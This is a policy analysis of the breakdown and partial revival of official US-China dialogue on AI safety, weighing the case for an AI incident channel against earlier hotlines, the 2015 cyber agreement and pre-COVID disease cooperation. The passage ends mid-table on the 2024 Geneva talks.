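# The breakdown and partial return of US-China cooperation on AI safety and security

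## The argument that missing US-China talks make AI more dangerous

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments held official talks about its dangers once, in May 2024, and not again in the next two years. Scholars and former officials in both countries have argued that the lack of talks made AI more dangerous. A serious accident or attack involving AI could hurt both countries, or hurt one and look like the work of the other, and the two governments had no agreed channel for discussing it. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks and set up such a channel.

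The argument for a channel between the US and China in particular is that they lead other countries in AI. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the think tank IAPS, Karson and Koh give this lead as their reason for a two-country arrangement, since fewer parties are easier to coordinate and have fewer competing agendas. Estimates of the gap between the two countries differ. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire, who had led US policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, put China eight months behind in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. In September Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On either estimate, if a US model acquires a dangerous ability, a Chinese model will probably have it within a year or two, and rules that bind only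 US companies will not cover it.

The official record is short. Scholars at Fudan University trace it to the presidents' summit in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to the Geneva talks of 14 May 2024, described in Sun and Zhang's *Keeping the genie bottled* (2024). In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was still the two governments' only concrete understanding on AI when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared in 2026. A gap followed the Lima meeting and began to close when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry then confirmed, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), that the two governments would hold a dialogue. In Washington in September, they agreed on an incident channel for telling each other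 about serious events involving AI. The US text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included the point.

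All of this is official, or "Track 1", dialogue, in which representatives of the two governments talk in their official roles. In unofficial, or "Track 2", dialogue, the participants are scholars, scientists or former officials who cannot bind their governments. These unofficial talks never stopped. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, for example, have convened one on AI and national security since 2019 (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*). MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) also lists a mixed, or "Track 1.5", meeting of Chinese agencies, think tanks and US participants for August. The complaint about the gap is therefore about official talks. A professor can explain a testing method in an unofficial meeting, but cannot assure a defence ministry during a crisis that its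 rival has not launched an attack.

### The premises

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, sets out one of the fuller versions of the argument; she is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Karson and Koh defend a more limited version from the US side. Neither text lays the reasoning out as a proof, but it comes to this:

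1. Some harms from AI cross borders.
2. A rival government may mistake an AI accident for a deliberate attack.
3. Neither state can contain every harm alone.
4. Through talks, officials gain early warning, shared terms and known contacts.
5. Therefore the absence of talks raises the expected damage from AI.

The first four are empirical claims, and the evidence for them is of very unequal quality.

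The premise that some harms cross borders is the easiest to support. The test is a record of incidents in which the operator, the system and the victim were in different countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, finds that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. Borders do little to limit such operations. Harm can also spread through trade. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an argument by S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang that a cyberattack which shut down large parts of Chinese manufacturing would affect the world much as the COVID pandemic did. That is a projection, and how large and how frequent cross-border harms are remains an open question.

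The claim about mistaken attacks describes what strategists call inadvertent escalation, in which a crisis worsens because one side misreads an event or crosses a line it did not know existed. In Xiao's scenario, an AI system issues a false warning, misclassifies an object or takes a cyber action that nobody ordered. The other government sees the effect but has little time or information to find the cause. Because it already distrusts its rival, it assumes the act was hostile and retaliates. The first government, knowing it ordered no attack, sees the retaliation as unprovoked.

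The story is plausible, but Xiao cites no actual case. Her own institute, the Center for International Security and Strategy, has made the same point about cyber incidents, but that adds little independent support. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who wants clear limits on military AI, told VOA that concrete scenarios of AI errors starting or widening a war are still lacking. Evidence from earlier crises would help, since it can show how officials judged ambiguous events and how often they got them wrong. So would a controlled exercise in which several teams of officials face the same ambiguous AI failure, only some of them can contact the other side, and researchers compare what the teams do.

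McGuire, a leading sceptic, partly accepts the third premise. He writes that a biological weapon built with AI by a non-state actor could be catastrophic for both countries, and that in the long run such risks will require cooperation. The problem is clearest with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that almost all Chinese models are open-weight. An earlier article by MacCarthy and Schonander cites an evaluation in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than US models did. Regulating US laboratories, however strictly, would not change that. One could test the premise by checking whether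 measures open to a single government, such as patching its own networks or restricting its own companies, would have been enough in known incidents. One clear case where they would not have been enough makes the premise true as worded, but how strongly it supports the argument depends on how many such cases there are.

The fourth premise is the weak one, and some of the best evidence against it comes from people who favour talks. Karson and Koh report that calls on the existing Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in past crises. They conclude that a hotline for AI needs to be faster, with more technical expertise, agreed procedures and better protection from politics. A sceptic could equally conclude that the hotline is not the problem. The two sides may also mean different things by the same terms. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, gives the example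 of Xi's call in July for "secure and controllable" AI, and writes that such words can refer to protecting users or to protecting domestic technology against foreign threats.

Kimmel also polled 13 people on twelve possible topics for official talks. The seven former US officials thought productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other six, who came from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work, were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of the 13 through his own professional contacts, so the poll is weak evidence, though it may be meaningful that those who had negotiated with Beijing expected less from it. The proper test of a channel is whether someone answers under strain, how soon, and whether the answer changes a decision.

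Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Expected damage is the probability of each kind of incident multiplied by the damage it would do, summed over all kinds. Talks might lower the probability, for instance by spreading better tests, or lower the damage, by bringing help sooner or stopping a retaliation. But they might also add to expected damage if one side uses them to extract useful technology, or if both sides relax because of empty promises. The argument therefore needs a further premise, which its advocates seldom state, that talks would reduce expected damage by more than they would add to it. It also needs to assume that officials would have used the missing channel, since otherwise its absence makes no difference.

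### Three classes of risk

How much talks can help depends on what has gone wrong. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, meaning those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. (EU law uses "systemic" differently.) Xiao proposes the same classes as an agenda for US-China talks. The civilian examples are well known. Military examples appear in other sources, such as Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*.

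| Class | Military example | Civilian example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Terrorists strike without notice using AI-enabled lethal drones, a danger that Asialink raises | Criminals use AI-generated content for fraud and blackmail, which Bengio and colleagues call well documented |
| Malfunction | An AI system gives an erroneous warning that a rival reads as hostile, as Xiao fears | An AI agent produces flawed code and does harm before a person can step in, a risk that Bengio and colleagues describe |
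| Systemic risk | Commanders under wartime pressure come to rely on machine recommendations, as Liao warned VOA | Demand falls for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing, of which Bengio and colleagues see some signs |

Bengio and colleagues include attackers linked to states in their account of malicious use, but Xiao narrows it to misuse "by nonstate actors". Karson and Koh make the same distinction and would send clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state to other mechanisms. This makes diplomatic sense because the two governments are on the same side against terrorists and criminals. But the distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. The channel exists for the first hours of a cyberattack, when the victim often does not know whether a gang, a foreign ministry's contractor or a runaway program is responsible.

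Systemic risks raise a different difficulty because they can develop slowly. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response, and they expressly exclude problems with a slow onset. A change in the labour market would not prompt either government to call the other. Xiao thinks systemic risks, among which she includes child protection and employment, may be the least politically sensitive class and so the easiest place to show goodwill. She may well be right, but two years without talks also did the least harm on these topics. The military example in the same row is politically difficult and develops quickly once a crisis has begun.

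### What a channel is for

Talks can serve at least four purposes: warning of an incident, clarifying intent, sharing safety methods and agreeing on limits. These purposes place very different demands on the two governments.

Warnings are the least demanding form of cooperation. One government tells the other that something has happened, for example that thieves have stolen the weights of a powerful model (the numerical values that make up the trained system) and are spreading them. The recipient need not trust the sender's motives, since it can check its own networks. Xiao would start here, with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a well-developed system for reporting AI incidents at home.

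Clarifying intent is harder, because an attacker would also claim it was an accident. The claim is credible only if it comes with something a guilty party would be reluctant to give, such as technical detail about the fault or help in shutting the system down. Karson and Koh's proposed channel would carry only technical facts and exclude attribution, the question of who was responsible. That may protect the channel from quarrels, but officials would have to infer innocence from the facts supplied.

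Experts can share safety methods in ordinary times, without a hotline, by comparing how they test a model before release and how they keep it under control afterwards. MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to do this and very little else. Under their plan, each side would adopt the safeguards it finds useful, without seeking concessions in return. They describe this approach as "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

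An agreement on limits states what neither side will do. The 2024 nuclear statement is a mild form because, as MacCarthy and Schonander read it, neither government made its policy depend on the other's. Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. Stricter limits raise the problem of verifying that the other side keeps its word.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Biden and Xi affirmed a limit on AI in the same year that their governments' AI talks began and stalled. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body with four tasks (shared definitions, routine exchange of information, notification procedures and review after an incident), none of which requires either side to accept a limit on its AI.

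### The main objections

McGuire argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to gain access to the technology it needs to catch up. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that promises about AI cannot be checked, because a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that violates it. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* summarises the view of some Chinese experts that the United States should first strengthen its rules at home if it is truly worried about advanced AI.

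McGuire's objection concerns the drawbacks of talking, a premise that advocates tend to leave out. It is strongest when experts exchange methods that could also improve a model. Sharing a telephone number reveals little, and McGuire accepts a dialogue confined to safety so long as tighter export controls accompany it. The R Street objection applies to limits but hardly at all to warnings, and its author praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

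The appeal to domestic rules is compatible with every premise of the argument, and poor incident reporting in both countries gives it some support. But domestic regulation is harder to separate from US-China talks than this appeal implies. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that fear of losing a race to China has become a standing argument in Washington against regulating the speed of AI development, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones.

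## How earlier US-China channels held up in a crisis

The United States and China have had some form of crisis line for almost thirty years, long enough to check whether such channels work. Their channels in three fields have served different purposes. The military lines exist mainly to clarify intent, the 2015 agreement set a limit on commercial hacking, and American disease experts in Beijing were a source of early warning.

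### From the Hainan collision to the balloon

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese J-8 fighter collided over the South China Sea, about 110 kilometres from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed at an air base on the island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The two presidents already had a hotline, under an agreement that Asia Times dates to 1997, and under a 1998 maritime agreement officers from the two militaries met to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Neither seems to have helped in the first hours. By US accounts, Chinese officials did not take calls, and about twelve hours passed before the American ambassador could see a senior Chinese diplomat. The crew went home after the ambassador signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the plane's landing without verbal clearance.

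The slow start was alarming, but it is hard to show that it did much damage. Neither government thought the collision was the start of an attack. They argued about whose pilot was at fault and about a plane full of secret equipment, and a working telephone would not have settled either dispute.

US defence officials proposed a direct line to the Chinese military in the early 2000s, according to War on the Rocks. The Pentagon announced a formal agreement on 29 February 2008, after George W. Bush raised the idea with Hu Jintao the previous September (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). Defense Secretary Robert Gates tested the line that April. He congratulated his Chinese counterpart on a promotion, and they discussed avoiding miscalculation (Baker, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008).

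In October 2008 the Chinese military suspended exchanges with the US. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009) describes such suspensions as a way to press for concessions, including an end to the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power and to arms sales to Taiwan. The United States has also suspended military contacts, after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, and resumed them in 1993 (Kan, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, 2014). Because both governments have withheld contact when they objected to the other's conduct, these channels are least dependable in a crisis, when they are most needed.

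Two voluntary memoranda followed in 2014, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on safe behaviour when ships and aircraft meet. A 2015 annex set out how to use the telephone link, now with video, in a crisis. Its stated purpose is to "improve and normalize mutual notification of military crisis information", according to the text published by the USC US-China Institute. The annex was voluntary, so neither side was obliged to answer a call. When a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, the two sides apparently did not use the link, according to Pacific Forum (2022). China returned the drone within a week.

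The longest recent break began on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military meetings: talks between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. It also halted talks on climate and several kinds of police cooperation. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post, says Beijing suspended "the hotline". The telephone link was not on the ministry's list, but the difference was small in practice, as Politico reported that week that senior Chinese officers had not returned several calls from their American counterparts.

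On 4 February 2023 a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, which Washington called a surveillance craft and Beijing a weather balloon blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately requested a call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. That week, CNN (2023) quoted a Pentagon statement that China had declined the request, and The Washington Times (2023) carried the Chinese defence ministry's reason, that the shootdown had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Many later accounts instead describe a hotline call that nobody picked up; The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, for example, describes it as "unanswered". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, China had also rebuffed Austin some weeks earlier, when he wanted to discuss a Chinese J-11 fighter that had flown within 20 feet of a US RC-135 surveillance plane.

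One episode, in the autumn of 2020, went better. Beijing read a series of US actions as possible preparation for an attack on Chinese outposts in the South China Sea. Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) credits US officials with helping to calm matters by saying through defence channels that no attack was planned or under way. The heads of the two defence ministries were not in contact at the time, and would not be until April 2022. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US officer, later told the Senate that he had called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021 to give the same assurance.

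The 2020 scare comes closest of these cases to the misreading that advocates of AI talks fear. Beijing had reason to listen because it was the anxious party. The exchange was also private, whereas taking Austin's call in 2023 would have meant talking publicly to the government that had just shot down a Chinese balloon. The episode suggests that the public record understates how often these channels work, because a refused call makes the news within days, while Milley's calls became widely known only when a book described them in September 2021.

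### Why Beijing may see a hotline as a licence

American officers see a hotline as a safety device. They assume that US and Chinese forces will keep encountering each other at close range, that someone will eventually make a mistake, and that a quick explanation could stop it from turning into a fight.

Beijing objects to American surveillance planes and warships regularly operating near China's coast, while Chinese forces seldom operate near America's. Chinese officials can argue that the Americans could prevent accidents by staying away, whereas a hotline makes it safer for them to keep operating near China. Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported that the defence ministry's spokesman, Tan Kefei, said that year that Washington should not claim to want a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific". Michael Green, who advised two US presidents on Asia, told The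 Christian Science Monitor that China is wary of any step that might normalise conduct it considers provocative. According to Fortune (2023), Chinese leaders think the Americans want a hotline so that they can talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation.

This is an argument about moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. If a hotline halved the expected damage from each collision, but the United States felt safer and flew twice as many missions, the total expected damage would stay the same and China would have twice as many spy flights off its coast. On this view, Beijing gains something from silence, because American commanders may keep a greater distance if they cannot be sure of being able to explain an accident.

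The reasoning is sound if the United States adjusts its patrols according to whether military channels are open, but there is little sign that it does. The Chinese J-11 intercepted the American RC-135 in December 2022, more than four months after Beijing cancelled the military talks. The Pentagon's 2023 report on Chinese military power counted more than 180 risky intercepts of US aircraft in the region over two years, more than in the previous decade. The two-year period began before Pelosi's visit, so the suspension cannot have caused the whole rise, but the count shows that the Americans were still flying and that Chinese pilots were coming closer. The next year's report described fewer such intercepts after contacts resumed. Xi may have ordered both changes because he wanted calmer relations, in which case the talks themselves contributed little.

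A second explanation for the silence is that Chinese officers may be unable to answer. According to Pacific Forum, senior officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) have no authority to speak to a foreign military during a crisis until civilian party leaders have approved what they will say. A faster phone line would not speed up that approval. Officers waiting for instructions would be silent at first and talk later, roughly as Chinese officials did in 2001, whereas a government that objects to the call on principle would refuse it and give a reason, as Beijing did in 2023. Both explanations are probably true. Chinese leaders could reduce the delay by approving procedures in advance, but the refusals can end only if Beijing changes its view of what it would gain from talking.

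Beijing does not always refuse US calls in a crisis, as the autumn of 2020 shows, so Chen's *A Crisis in Communication* (2023) overstates the case in describing its approach as "consistently refusing" them. Nor does China reject hotlines in general. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* lists battalion- and brigade-level lines with India, which the two armies set up ad hoc during active conflicts. There Chinese soldiers face an opponent at close range on a disputed border, and both armies need to know what is happening on the ground. A line between US and Chinese theatre commanders, by contrast, remains "largely aspirational". Chen recommends building trust first and keeping the hotline for true emergencies, but officials who never use a line in ordinary times will have had no practice when an emergency comes.

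### The Soviet precedents

The US hotline with Moscow did much to inspire American hopes for one with China. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, US officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. It used teletype rather than a telephone because written messages allow time for translation and thought.

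Moscow was the first to use the US-Soviet hotline in a crisis, when war broke out in the Middle East in June 1967. Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the US carrier aircraft heading for the scene had been sent to investigate. Soviet commanders watching the aircraft might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. The message worked because Johnson's explanation fitted what Soviet forces could observe.

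The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed on 25 May 1972, set rules to reduce daily friction between the US and Soviet navies. Ships had to keep clear of each other's formations. Commanders could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at passing vessels, and they had to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés, and their officers met every year to review them. Those meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Washington cut many other ties with Moscow. In 2022, by contrast, China cancelled its maritime safety meetings with the US within days of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

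China's position differs from the Soviet Union's. Soviet and American ships followed each other around the world, and each navy suffered from the other's recklessness, so both gained from a mutual rule. The US and China are not equally exposed to such behavior. The Soviet agreement also worked best in undisputed waters. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own and where Washington asserted a right of passage. The agreement covered the high seas and did not help resolve a dispute over whether the American ships had a right to be there. Many US-China encounters in the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait involve the same kind of dispute.

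The US and China agreed on rules for safe military encounters in a 2014 memorandum, which their navies still review every year. In a 2025 article quoted by The Watch, Kurt Campbell, a senior official on Asia under Biden, complained that the Chinese side had resisted codifying "even basic rules of the road". His complaint is fairer if he meant binding rules, because the memorandum is not binding.

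### Military contacts since November 2023

Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023. The maritime safety meetings resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. But in November 2024 China's defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin while both were at a conference in Laos. Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024) called this the first breakdown in a year. Beijing blamed US arms sales to Taiwan, the same grievance as in 2008.

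Military contacts grew under Trump. Pete Hegseth, his defence secretary, met Dong in Kuala Lumpur at the end of October 2025 and announced the next day that they had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate", as TRT World reported in *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*. In May 2026 Hegseth became the first Pentagon chief to accompany a president to Beijing since the two countries normalised relations in the 1970s, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). Maritime talks in Hawaii followed within weeks, though the Chinese side repeated its objection to "close-in reconnaissance". By early September the commander of the PLA's Eastern Theater, whose area includes the Taiwan Strait, had met the head of the US Indo-Pacific Command in Canada, the first contact at that level in two years.

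After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) put it. They have not yet signed it. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in early December that it was still being negotiated and that differing views inside the US administration had slowed progress. This time Beijing seems keener than Washington. World Journal's *防台海擦槍走火？*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much the memorandum should cover. An unnamed Chinese analyst told the Post that the existing forums suit only tactical incidents, such as a near miss between ships, and could not handle a crisis over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons.

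Officials from the two militaries also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. UA.News calls this the working group's first meeting, but China's defence ministry counts it as the fourth, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The group first met by video in October 2020, during the scare over the South China Sea.

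A US defence official said at the Chinese embassy in the summer of 2026 that Washington wanted such communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics", according to the U.S. Department of War's *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*. That is the right standard, but the revived contacts have yet to meet it, because they have grown while the two presidents were getting on well. The next large arms sale to Taiwan, or the next collision, will test whether they can.

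### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi announced a commitment more demanding than a hotline, which commits governments only to talk. According to the White House fact sheet, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

Each part of that wording narrows the promise. A government that quietly tolerates criminals can deny that it knowingly supports them. The agreement did not ban spying for military or political purposes, so it did not cover the theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US Office of Personnel Management. That theft came to light that summer, and American officials suspected China of carrying it out. Intent is even harder to prove, because plans for a jet engine are useful to both an air force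 and a manufacturer, and an outside investigator who finds them on a Chinese server cannot tell which one they were stolen for.

The two governments also agreed to respond to each other's requests for help dealing with malicious cyber activity, hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year, and set up a hotline for problems with those requests. War on the Rocks dates the hotline to 2016. There is little public record of its use, and it probably contributed little to whatever the agreement achieved.

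The best-known evidence comes from *Red Line Drawn* (2016), in which the security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or of serving Chinese state interests. The number of networks where these groups were active fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi announced the agreement that might seem to explain it.

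Several explanations fit that timing better than the agreement alone:

- **American pressure.** In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for cyberattacks, and shortly before Xi's visit the press reported that his administration was preparing to use them against Chinese firms.
- **Reform of the Chinese military.** Xi was fighting corruption in the PLA and bringing its scattered cyber units under central control, which would have curbed officers who stole secrets for private customers. The new Strategic Support Force, which took over much of this work, dates from the last day of 2015.
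- **Better concealment.** FireEye could count only what it detected. Fewer, more skilful intrusions would look the same in its figures as restraint.

These causes could have worked together. The threat of sanctions may have brought Xi to negotiate, and a public promise may then have helped him discipline his own hackers. FireEye pointed to a mixture of military reform, exposure and US action. It also observed 13 of the groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, so even the strongest evidence of success shows only a reduction.

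Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven US technology and pharmaceutical companies, starting the day after the announcement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The men allegedly reached many victims at once by breaking into firms that manage other companies' computer systems. Beijing denied the charges, as it denies commercial hacking in general.

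The intrusions returned during a trade war, which removed much of China's reason to please Washington. They also returned after the work had moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to detect. The pause may therefore have been real, or some intrusions may have continued unnoticed. Either way, the agreement seems to have held best when breaking it would have had serious consequences, but it had no means of imposing them itself. Either side could complain through its hotline, but the other did not have to admit that the complaint was true.

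### Disease control before COVID-19

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built up a staff in Beijing that worked with its Chinese counterpart. This was a different kind of channel, because its members also worked together in years without a crisis. The two agencies worked well together during an outbreak in 2013. On 31 March China announced the first human cases of a new bird flu, H7N9, and its scientists published genetic sequences of the virus the same day. The US CDC had a sample of the virus by 11 April.

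Marisa Taylor of Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC's staff in China had fallen from about 47 people to about 14 since Trump took office in January 2017. One of the lost posts belonged to Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist who trained Chinese field investigators from inside China's own disease control agency. She left in July 2019 after learning that the US government would end her post that September. The first known COVID-19 cases appeared in Wuhan about five months after she left. The CDC denied that losing her post had kept it from learning of the outbreak sooner.

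The denial is self-interested, but the sequence of events gives it some support. The cuts could have made the pandemic worse only if, without them, an American in Beijing would have heard of the outbreak earlier, the news would have reached Washington, and someone would have acted on it.

An American adviser at the Chinese disease control agency could have gained only a little time at the first step. Wuhan's doctors and laboratories had worrying results in the last days of December 2019, but the agency's head, George Gao, reportedly learned of the cluster on 30 December from documents circulating online. Wuhan announced 27 cases of pneumonia the next day. If local officials had not told Gao, an adviser in the same building would probably not have known much sooner. An adviser with former trainees in Wuhan might have heard from them by telephone, which could have gained several days, or perhaps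 nothing.

News did reach Washington. Gao spoke to Robert Redfield, the director of the US agency, in the first days of January. The United States soon offered to send experts, but Beijing did not take up the offer, and American specialists got in only in mid-February, as part of a World Health Organization mission. On 3 January, China's health commission had told laboratories not to publish findings on the virus without permission. The Associated Press later reported that government laboratories held back the virus's genome for more than a week after decoding it, until a Shanghai team published it without authorisation on 11 January. Chinese officials did not publicly acknowledge until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. More Americans in Beijing might have learned some of this privately, but they could not have made the Chinese government publish it.

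In *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, Lai, Ruktanonchai, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used a model of travel and infection to estimate that China would have had 66 per cent fewer cases by the end of February 2020 if it had imposed its measures one week earlier, and 95 per cent fewer if it had imposed them three weeks earlier. But the estimate is about the timing of Beijing's measures, which it could impose without an American channel.

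The case against the cuts is weakest at its last step, the claim that earlier warning would have improved the US response. The United States had the genome by 11 January and a confirmed case of its own by 21 January. It then lost most of February because the CDC's first test kits were faulty and federal rules slowed other laboratories in making their own. The government could not use the six weeks' warning it had, so a seventh week might not have helped much.

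The lost contacts probably deserve a small share of the blame, though that share could be larger or smaller than it appears. Friendly scientists can pass on doubts that no official would put in a statement, and such doubts leave few traces for historians. China also contributed to the loss of trust. The New York Times reported in August 2018 that China had withheld samples of the H7N9 virus from US researchers for more than a year, although it had shared the virus within two weeks in 2013.

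### Used, obeyed or missed

The military lines are mainly evidence of whether governments use a channel when they have one. They did in 2020, when one side wanted to share information and the other wanted to hear it. After the balloon incident, Washington wanted to explain itself but Beijing preferred to show anger. The 2015 agreement is evidence of whether governments keep their promises, and pressure to comply seems to have mattered more than the arrangements for discussing compliance. The disease case is the best evidence of whether losing a channel matters. Some information was probably lost, but the greater obstacle was that Beijing withheld what it knew.

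This record weakens the premise that a channel alone gives officials early warning and known contacts, though it doesn't refute the argument for talks. Officials gain these when the government with the information sees a benefit in sharing it. That condition will be hard to meet for the planned AI incident channel, because the government that knows most about an AI accident will often have the strongest reason to hide it. That government is more likely to share what it knows if it sees silence as dangerous for itself, as it would if its rival were about to mistake the accident for an attack.

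## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and the two years without a second round

The official US-China talks on AI ended after one meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, before any crisis could test them. The two governments had never agreed on the meeting's purpose.

### The mandate from Woodside

Biden and Xi ordered the talks at their summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) states that the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and "improve AI safety". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "government talks on AI" and a working group on narcotics among the things to strengthen, without mentioning risk or safety. Xi described AI as a field for mutually beneficial cooperation. He also complained that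 American export controls seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, and Biden told him that the United States would keep protecting its advanced technology.

American officials therefore went to Geneva to discuss dangerous models, while Chinese officials went to discuss AI in general, and China's most pressing problem with AI was its supply of chips. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) noted the day after that meeting that neither side had made the form or substance of the talks clear. Sheehan also warned that Chinese agencies were competing over AI. The Cyberspace Administration wrote the domestic rules, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit.

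Former Biden officials disagree even about which side wanted to talk. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the US pushed hard for talks and at first got a "cold shoulder", until Beijing decided it had little to lose. McGuire, who worked on the same council, writes that the Chinese government had long sought such a dialogue. They could both be right if Beijing wanted a dialogue about AI but had little interest in one confined to safety. That would also explain why the two accounts of the summit differ.

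### What happened in Geneva

An American official kept expectations low before the talks, saying that they would not aim at particular results and that he expected no joint statement (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*). The Chinese announcement listed the agenda as technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern" (Xinhua, 2024, *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*). The last item was broad enough to include export controls.

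Each government published a summary afterwards. The White House released *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese summary is available in a full translation by Geopolitechs and in a shorter official English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of delegation | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
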